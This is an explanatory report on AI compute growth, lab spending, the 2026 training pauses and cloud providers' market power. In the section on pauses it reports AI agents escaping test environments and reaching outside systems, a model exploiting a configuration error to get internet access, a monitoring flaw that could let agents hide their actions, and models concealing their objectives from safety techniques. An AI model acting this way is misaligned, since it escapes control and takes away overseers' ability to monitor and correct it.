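The oldest way to turn more compute into AI progress is a larger training run. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, its errors fall as the lab adds compute and data, following formulas called scaling laws. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six), or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, which produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

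The new data centres leave room for much larger runs. Colossus 2 has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If a single run could use all of it at a third of peak speed, it would match Grok 4's total in about six days:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (1.5 million × 1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 3) ≈ 505,000 seconds.

In nine months the same machines could perform nearly 50 times as many operations as Grok 4 required. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach that size around the end of 2027, so one existing campus could in principle sustain that growth until then.

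Yet a better model doesn't always need a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts a problem many times, software grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. "Reasoning models" learn to work through a problem at length before they answer in this way.

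OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. Training compute had been growing about fivefold a year since well before these models appeared, so its growth can't explain the faster pace by itself. However, Epoch has little data on the closed labs' training runs after early 2025, so it could have missed a jump in compute. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, because the model has to generate every attempt.

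Labs also use compute for experiments, and these use more of it than one would guess from the size of the finished models. If OpenAI had spent a year running half of its end-2025 fleet, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, on research at a third of peak speed, it would have used about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take less than 3% of that, and the rest could go to smaller trials of new methods and data. Epoch AI notes that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. More trials should produce more useful ideas, but labs publish few of their failures, so outsiders can't tell how many more.

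A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation for each answer, either by writing out more intermediate steps or by making many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Qwen3-4B, a small model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers had it combine its own attempts. In another of their examples, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Extra computation only helps within limits, and it helped earlier models much less, because reinforcement learning later taught models to use it well.

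Labs hope AI agents will eventually do much of the research. TheZvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, is the company's core business plan. If that works, a lab with more compute could run more AI researchers, and progress would depend on compute much more directly than it does now.

*Anthropic*, by the market-research firm Sacra, describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents searched datasets for 21 hours, used 210 million tokens and helped identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. Even at $50 per million tokens, the output price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, the tokens would cost only $10,500. One such project doesn't need a gigawatt of power, though thousands running all year might. Sacra also cites a report that Anthropic's 15-person chip-design team uses Claude for engineering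 work, but the report gave no figure for the time saved.

### Research and paying customers compete for the same machines

The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell to about half in 2025, but the amount of research compute still rose because the fleet grew so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A year later, half of its fleet was more than twice that number.

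For Anthropic, Tom's Hardware has worked out a split from the prospectus:

| Anthropic's compute spending, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.50 on research, training and internal use for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Kahn reports a larger sum for research and development in Fortune, $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs. That can't all be compute, because Anthropic's compute bill for all purposes was $8.95 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and nearly $9 billion according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion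 Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. The $9.7 billion may be Anthropic's entire research budget, including salaries.

A year earlier, Anthropic's split had been close to even, like OpenAI's. But the two companies count compute differently. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the capacity that runs Claude on its partners' clouds, whereas OpenAI's figures exclude Microsoft's machines. If including those machines raised OpenAI's total by a quarter, research would make up about 40% of its compute in 2025 instead of half.

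Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose the split. Because it is short of compute, chips used for experiments could otherwise be earning revenue. Customers still help research more than they hinder it, because their payments finance the next expansion of compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. The cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, while spending on research, training and internal use rose almost fivefold.

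Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because prices change. According to Sacra, Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, more than for the first half of the year. Costly short-term capacity made up about half of the third-quarter bill, so the number of machines grew less than the bill did.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Researchers combine hardware and software progress in a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. If training compute only doubles and efficiency still triples, effective compute grows sixfold.

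These factors multiply, so their contributions should be compared on a logarithmic scale. Compute accounts for ln 5 ÷ ln 15, or about 59%, of the original growth. The hyperscalers' new buildings account for only part of that, since labs have also increased training compute by training models for longer and by using a larger share of existing chips.

The threefold figure for efficiency is disputed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Their interval of 5 to 14 months allows anything from 1.8-fold to more than fivefold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations separately on small models and searched the literature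 for others. These innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold gain over the eleven years, or roughly 1.5-fold a year, while the earlier work implies a 22,000-fold gain, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Much of the difference comes from a single change, replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a developer with little compute gains much less from it. Labs also need compute to find new algorithms, because they have to test them. For both reasons, efficiency would probably stop tripling every year if compute growth fell sharply.

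A simple way to include this is to assume that efficiency always grows as a fixed power of compute. For fivefold compute growth to go with threefold efficiency growth, the power must be ln 3 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.68. Twofold compute growth then gives an efficiency gain of only 2^0.68, or 1.6-fold:

| Yearly compute growth | Yearly efficiency growth | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a 15-fold gain |
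|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 12 months |
| 2× | 3×, unaffected | 6× | 18 months |
| 2× | 1.6×, tied to compute | 3.2× | 28 months |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same kind of dependence to predict what AI systems will be able to do. Its measure is the "50% time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. It predicts future growth from

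future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth,

where growth means the rate on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year, the horizon grows at ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or 43%, of its former rate. A horizon that used to double every six months would then take 14 months.

Suppose the 50% horizon is ten hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take four doublings. That would take two years at the old rate and about four years and eight months at the new one, a delay of roughly 32 months. If the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, is two and a half hours, it would need six doublings to reach 160 hours, and the delay would be about four years.

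The paper doesn't assume a sudden drop like this one. It uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, reported in the press in 2025, and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Early milestones arrive while compute is still growing fast. Longer tasks and higher reliability come later, when growth has slowed, so the paper finds longer delays for them.

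The main difficulty with this model is that past data can't easily confirm it. Compute and time horizons have both grown at fairly steady rates, and the ratio between two steady growth rates is constant whether or not one trend causes the other. The estimates also draw only on OpenAI's history, because OpenAI has the most data on both. And if AI agents take over much of the research, they might find better algorithms even on a fixed number of machines, whereas the model assumes that horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. Still, an estimate that keeps efficiency growing threefold regardless of compute seems too optimistic, so the bottom two rows of the table are best read as the ends of a range.

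### Could better algorithms make large clouds unnecessary?

Some evidence suggests that AI progress doesn't depend on compute alone. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally have much less compute than the leading American labs, yet their models follow closely behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using its capabilities index, it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates use different methods, so open models probably caught up more slowly than these figures suggest.

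Efficiency gains also quickly lower the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factof about 4.5 a year. A model that takes $1 billion of compute to train today would take about $224 million in a year, $50 million in two years and $11 million in three, so a company content with the abilities of three years ago has little need for a giant cluster.

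The largest labs keep advancing, however, and they can use new algorithms too. With efficiency tripling every year, a developer with a hundredth of their compute would need more than four years to match their current training runs, even if every improvement worked equally well at small scale. Followers do better than this suggests because they can copy methods that the leaders have already paid to discover. Copying helps them stay close behind, but it would help much less if nobody were ahead.

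Open models don't remove the need for data centres either. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Many customers rent access to the model from companies such as Fireworks, which run it on their own or rented servers. Small models that match bigger ones by "thinking" for longer also save computation in training partly by using more of it on every answer. This can be well worth it for a few difficult questions, but a service with a billion users would need more machines.

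Cheaper models have so far increased the demand for compute. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. It estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion and the company still ran short of machines. This is one company during an unusual boom, and price cuts will not always bring in so much new use. For now, though, efficiency makes large clouds unnecessary only for work that doesn't require the newest models or serve very many people.

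### What limits the growth of compute

Training runs may soon stop getting longer, which would slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a lab that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can still finish ahead. On current trends, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless labs compensated by using more chips at once, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites.

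Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A single training run can still grow faster than the world's total capacity for years because it uses so little of it, but the leading labs' whole fleets can't, as the example of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rising share showed. Rental prices already reflect the scarcity, having risen about 30% in early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic has begun to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centres, partly to control these costs.

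AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory beside their processors to supply them with data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a shortage can delay finished chips even when there are enough processors. Reasoning models and agents need a lot of it because they have to keep long texts in memory while they run.

The power supply determines how soon the chips can start running. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity that will open in 2028 has to be under construction by the end of 2026. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 today. Builders can work on several sites at once if they can get enough electricity.

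Money may be the hardest limit. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year, which together almost exactly account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the build-out.

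Once the leading labs can no longer take capacity from other users, growing their compute fourfold a year would require compute production to grow fourfold a year too. If chips keep improving at the current rate, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

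AI progress would continue if spending growth slowed. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, each year's purchases would still deliver about 49% more compute than the last. If growth in training compute slowed to the same rate while efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow at a little over half its recent pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency gains slowed along with compute growth, it would grow at about a quarter of its recent pace.

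## Does rapid expansion make advanced AI harder to keep safe?

A slower build-out would not stop AI progress, but it would probably slow it. That matters to people who worry about advanced AI because safety research, testing and lawmaking all take time. Critics also object to how the expansion works: labs owe money for compute whether or not they use it, data centres can run very many copies of a new model, and cloud companies earn more when customers use AI more.

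### Less time for research and law

The most common argument that rapid expansion makes advanced AI harder to keep safe is that more compute makes AI capabilities grow faster, while the work of making AI safe doesn't speed up to match. If both are true, a faster build-out means that labs will have done less safety work by the time they reach each level of capability.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September that labs must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, though he blamed AI's growing role in building its successors more than data centres. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company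 was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

The first premise holds up fairly well. Cutting the yearly growth of training compute from fivefold to twofold would make a year of progress take roughly 6 to 16 months longer. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, so a slower build-out might provide a useful part of that time. However, AI's own contribution to research speeds progress up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so that a year's progress takes little more than six months.

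The second premise is harder to judge, because safety researchers need compute and capable models too. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly. Models also do some of the safety research, so a lab with more compute can do more of it.

But the same models can make that research less trustworthy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, could undermine the safety research it performs. The company also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

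Anthropic's delay of its next large training run suggests that staff time limits safety work at least as much as compute does. When it postponed the run, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from model development to alignment projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Both figures come from Anthropic, and the number of issues doesn't show how serious they were, but the figures are evidence that a lab can make good use of a few extra weeks.

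A bigger data centre may help safety researchers, but it doesn't help lawmakers pass laws faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to greet another tree. He writes that in only four years, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The argument that AI is advancing too fast to keep up with is therefore more convincing about law than about research.

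### Does a fixed compute bill discourage a pause?

A second worry is that labs owe cloud providers large sums regardless of use. If a lab pauses training or withholds a finished model, it may lose revenue while its bills stay the same, so it has a reason to keep going even when it has doubts about safety. Kahn emphasises that Anthropic is tied to its suppliers for years, while its own customers can leave at any time. R&D World adds that stock-market investors want to see costly compute turn into revenue every quarter.

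How much the contract itself matters depends on what else the lab can do with the machines. Suppose a lab stops some work that uses compute costing *C* a month, and could move the machines to other work worth *W*. Without a commitment, it could choose between saving *C* and earning *W*. With one, it can only earn *W*. The commitment therefore raises the monthly cost of pausing by

max(0, *C* − *W*).

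If the machines would stand idle, *W* is zero and the lab wastes the whole bill. If customers are waiting to use them, *W* may exceed *C*, and then the commitment adds nothing to the cost of pausing. The lab still loses whatever the paused work would have earned, but it would lose that under any contract.

Anthropic is currently much closer to the second case, because customer demand has consistently exceeded what its shared pool of compute can supply, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If two-thirds of that pays for machines used for research, training and internal work, as in the first half of 2026, leaving them all idle for six weeks would waste about $5.4 billion. This is an upper limit. Postponing one training run must cost far less, because other research continues and paying customers can use some of the freed machines.

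The pauses of 2026 offer a partial test of whether rapid expansion makes advanced AI harder to keep safe. That summer, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

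By September, people inside the industry were calling for a slower pace. Employees had written an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used the phrase in his essay and linked to the letter. He wanted outside evaluators embedded in every frontier lab, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China, but he didn't ask labs to stop training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both expressed support, though neither endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India points out in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

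Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, at most eleven days after the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks after training resumed, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

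Anthropic's largest step was to delay pre-training a new frontier model. In its October prospectus, it disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented what was probably the same delay as part of a wider safety programme. Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend it if the safety work wasn't ready. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. The training run had not yet begun, although some headlines called the delay a halt.

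Anthropic has also delayed releasing finished models. It held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It recently paused general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives these delays little credit, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for the original November date.

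Compute contracts have no documented role in any of these decisions. The labs cited security and alignment as the reasons for their pauses, and neither is known to have shortened or rejected a pause because of its compute bills. Anthropic did warn investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but it would face those risks even if it rented every machine by the hour. The lack of documentation is weak evidence that contracts played no role, because outsiders would probably never hear about a lab deciding against a pause over its compute bill. All the training pauses were also short, which is consistent with pausing being expensive for any reason.

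Investors have not visibly punished Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose by 7 to 8% on the day of the November essay, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced index funds to buy. Anthropic's legal form also gives its directors some protection, because a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose.

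So far, competition seems to discourage pauses more than fixed bills do. That could change if demand fell. Machines would then sit idle and *C* − *W* would be large, just when the lab had less revenue to pay for them. The lab would be under pressure to release anything that might bring customers back. Compute was scarce in 2026, so that year is little guide to how labs would behave if demand fell.

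### Very many copies at once

A lab needs far more chips to train a model than to run one copy of it, so once training ends, it can run a great many copies on the same machines. If the new model has dangerous abilities or hidden flaws, every copy shares them, and people may have little time to notice. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, made a similar argument in 2022, estimating that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year.

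The number of copies can be estimated from

*N* = (*F* × *P* × *u*) ÷ (2 × *A* × *r*),

where *F* is the number of H100-equivalents, *P* is an H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second), *u* is the fraction of that speed the lab achieves, *A* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *r* is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. The 2 appears because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and writes 50 tokens a second, each copy needs 10^13 operations a second. At 5% of its 8-bit peak, an H100 performs about 10^14, enough for about ten copies. A tenth of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could run about 1.2 million.

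These inputs are illustrative. A frontier model may be larger, and agents that keep long texts in memory need more hardware, so the true number could easily be a tenth of this estimate. That would still be about 120,000 copies, more than 20 times Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300, which TheZvi takes from the prospectus.

A lab doesn't need idle machines to have this capacity. It can stop serving an older model and load a new one onto the same chips, or use a cluster that has just finished a training run. Critics often call this capacity spare, which doesn't fit the shortage of 2026. The shortage makes reusing chips more expensive, but not much slower.

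Copies that work on AI research are a particular concern, because they could speed up the creation of the next model. As a small safeguard, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security research, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

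In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each AI generation absurdly short. If AI goes through six more generations once it begins to improve itself, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei called valuable in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days. Even those totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models would keep working on the next generation during each wait. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, but for now the wait is mainly a test of whether such a rule can work.

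Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts about hardware. If labs stop improving their models while chips accumulate, progress could jump suddenly when they restart, a problem known as compute overhang. Altman argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI early and gradually would be safer, partly because less unused hardware would have accumulated. The effect grows with the length of the pause. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, it will have 17% more after a six-week delay and four times as much after a one-year delay. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause in training while construction continues, but it doesn't support faster construction, because slower construction would also leave fewer unused chips at the end of a pause.

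### Would rivals build anyway?

A lab or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to someone less careful. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also supports limits on China's access to advanced chips so that American labs can slow down without falling behind. TheZvi read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slower pace unless the whole industry slowed down too. Anthropic's November measures went a little further, since it adopted them without waiting for OpenAI.

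Governments have shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump dismissed the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit how fast either side builds.

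How much a rival would gain from a slowdown depends on how it makes progress. Many of the best open models come from Chinese labs, but they keep up partly by copying the leaders, so they would probably advance more slowly if the leaders did. Chinese companies also own only a small share of the world's AI compute. TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A rival with similar hardware is a more serious problem. If Anthropic stopped for a year, OpenAI could overtake it without copying anything. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one American lab and weaker against a limit that covers all American labs.

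Concentrated ownership could make such a limit easier to enforce. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that regulators can use compute to govern AI because large clusters are hard to hide, access to them can be withheld, and few companies supply the hardware. A government can regulate five hyperscalers more easily than thousands of small data centres. This is a good reason to prefer a few large owners to many small ones, but it has no bearing on how fast they should expand, since five companies would be just as easy to find if they built half as much.

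Oversight inside the labs has been difficult even with their cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-level access. According to TheZvi, the labs have given evaluators some access, but less than that promise implied, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Who is responsible for a model on someone else's cloud?

Cloud providers also earn more when a model is widely available, because customers use it more. Amazon and Google, for example, keep part of what Anthropic earns through their platforms. Critics infer that providers will favour early and broad release, and that labs which depend on them will find it hard to resist.

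There is little evidence that cloud providers press labs to release models sooner. One partnership bars the lab from releasing a model before it is available on the partner's cloud, which keeps the provider from falling behind but doesn't require the lab to release anything. When compute is scarce, a provider can also keep its machines busy without any particular new model. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for four months, and no cloud partner is known to have objected.

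The lab, the cloud provider and the customer share responsibility for a hosted model. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic trained the model, tested it for dangerous abilities and decided to release it. Amazon runs the machines and controls the bank's account, so it can look for abuse and cut off access. The bank decides what Claude may do inside its own software. This division can leave a gap in monitoring, because Amazon has stated in its Bedrock documentation that outside labs can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers. The lab, which knows the model best, has to rely on Amazon to notice misuse.

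If a hosted model caused serious harm, a court might have to decide which of these companies was at fault. In a passage that TheZvi quotes, Amodei proposes that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Under that rule, a lab might be liable for a danger it failed to test for, and a provider for abuse it ignored. But damages may not cover the worst cases, and Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

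Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each written safety rules for their own most capable models. In February 2025, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and had revised it twice by September 2025. All three companies test their models for certain dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold.

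| As published in 2025 | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | The same weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Form of the threshold | A critical capability in each area, such as helping a non-expert reliably make and use such a weapon | Four risk levels, from low to critical | Critical capability levels in most areas |
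| Response | No release without adequate safeguards | Safeguards must bring high or critical risk down to medium or low before release | A written case that the risk is acceptable before general release, and tighter security for the weights |
| Who decides | Senior executives | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside models it only hosts | Not covered | Written for Microsoft's own models | Not covered |

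Each company judges its own models, so the executives who approve a release work for the business that will profit from it. The frameworks also don't require a cloud provider to repeat the safety assessment of a model built by another lab. A provider can choose to test such a model or refuse to host it, but Anthropic does the main safety assessment of Claude whether customers use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

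Microsoft and OpenAI went further with a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. This is the clearest known case of a cloud company deploying a lab's model before the agreed safety review. The board was also designed for a partnership with one cloud provider. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell its models through any cloud, and the board has no authority over how Amazon or Google host them.

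## Do a few cloud companies hold too much power over AI?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google host other labs' models, decide who gets their next batch of chips, and sell their own models. A company has market power if it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. Market power is generally legal, but using it to shut out rivals may not be. Critics think the three companies can use such power against AI labs, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States have looked into parts of that claim.

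Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 68% of the global cloud market, according to 2024 Synergy Research Group figures cited in *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024). In the UK, Amazon and Microsoft each take up to 40% of customers' cloud spending, according to *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. Google has about 10%, Computer Weekly reports in *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. These figures cover websites, databases and storage as well as AI, so they don't measure the companies' power over AI labs.

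### Who gets scarce chips

When compute is short, a cloud provider has to choose which customers to serve first. If it has its own model, it may gain by making a rival lab wait, because some of the lab's customers might switch to the provider's model. FTC staff raised this possibility in 2025. Business Standard reported that Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its partners' conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute".

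Withholding capacity also costs the provider money. Suppose a unit of capacity would earn the provider a rental profit of *m* and support sales of *S* for the rival lab, and the provider would collect a fraction *f* of those sales in fees. If the provider keeps the capacity for its own model, a fraction *d* of the lost sales moves to that model, at a profit margin of *p*. Withholding pays only if

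*d* × *p* × *S* > *m* + *f* × *S*.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $7 for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. A cloud provider that rents Anthropic this compute and sells a competing model could profit from withholding the compute if enough of Anthropic's lost sales moved to its own model. This example assumes that the provider makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of rent and a 50% margin on its own model. If it collects no fees on Anthropic's sales, it would profit once 11% of the lost sales moved to its model. If half of the lost sales had gone through its platform at a 16% fee, the threshold would rise to 27%, because the provider would lose those fees as well as the rent.

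A cloud provider could plausibly withhold computing capacity from an AI lab to win customers for its own model, but this would not obviously be profitable. The provider might gain few customers, since many could switch to another lab's model instead. The lab might also find capacity elsewhere, and the provider may own shares in the lab, which would lose value.

No hyperscaler is publicly known to have cut a lab's computing capacity to help its own model. Google has the strongest reason to do so, since Gemini competes directly with Claude, yet it has promised Anthropic a very large amount of capacity. This is fairly good evidence that hyperscalers don't hold back the largest labs in this way. Their treatment of small developers is harder to judge, because providers don't publish their waiting lists.

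### The cost of leaving

The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud services was "not working well". It found that customers are discouraged from switching providers or using several at once by technical differences between clouds and by "egress fees", which providers charge customers to move data out of their data centres.

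If a cloud provider charged five cents per gigabyte to move data out, a company that stores a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would pay $50,000 to move it all. A company that keeps its data with Amazon but processes it on Google's machines would pay each time it sent the data across. These fees can add up for a business that works with video or large scientific datasets.

The fee for moving data is trivial for a frontier lab. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 2,800 gigabytes and would cost $140 to move. Adapting software to another company's chips costs far more. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient, according to Hindustan Times.

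Ordinary customers have a similar problem. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical differences were "the most important obstacle to switching or multi-cloud", according to *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026). Staff trained on one cloud also need time to learn another.

In March 2026, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers who switch providers, for at least 180 days. They also agreed to lower fees for customers who use several clouds. Amazon gives switching customers credits to cover the transfer and charges only its own costs for other transfers to a rival provider, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

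The CMA says that by October both companies had begun connecting their data centres directly with Google's. It still wants them to make it easier to manage users' identities and permissions across clouds. It also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree".

### Software tied to one cloud

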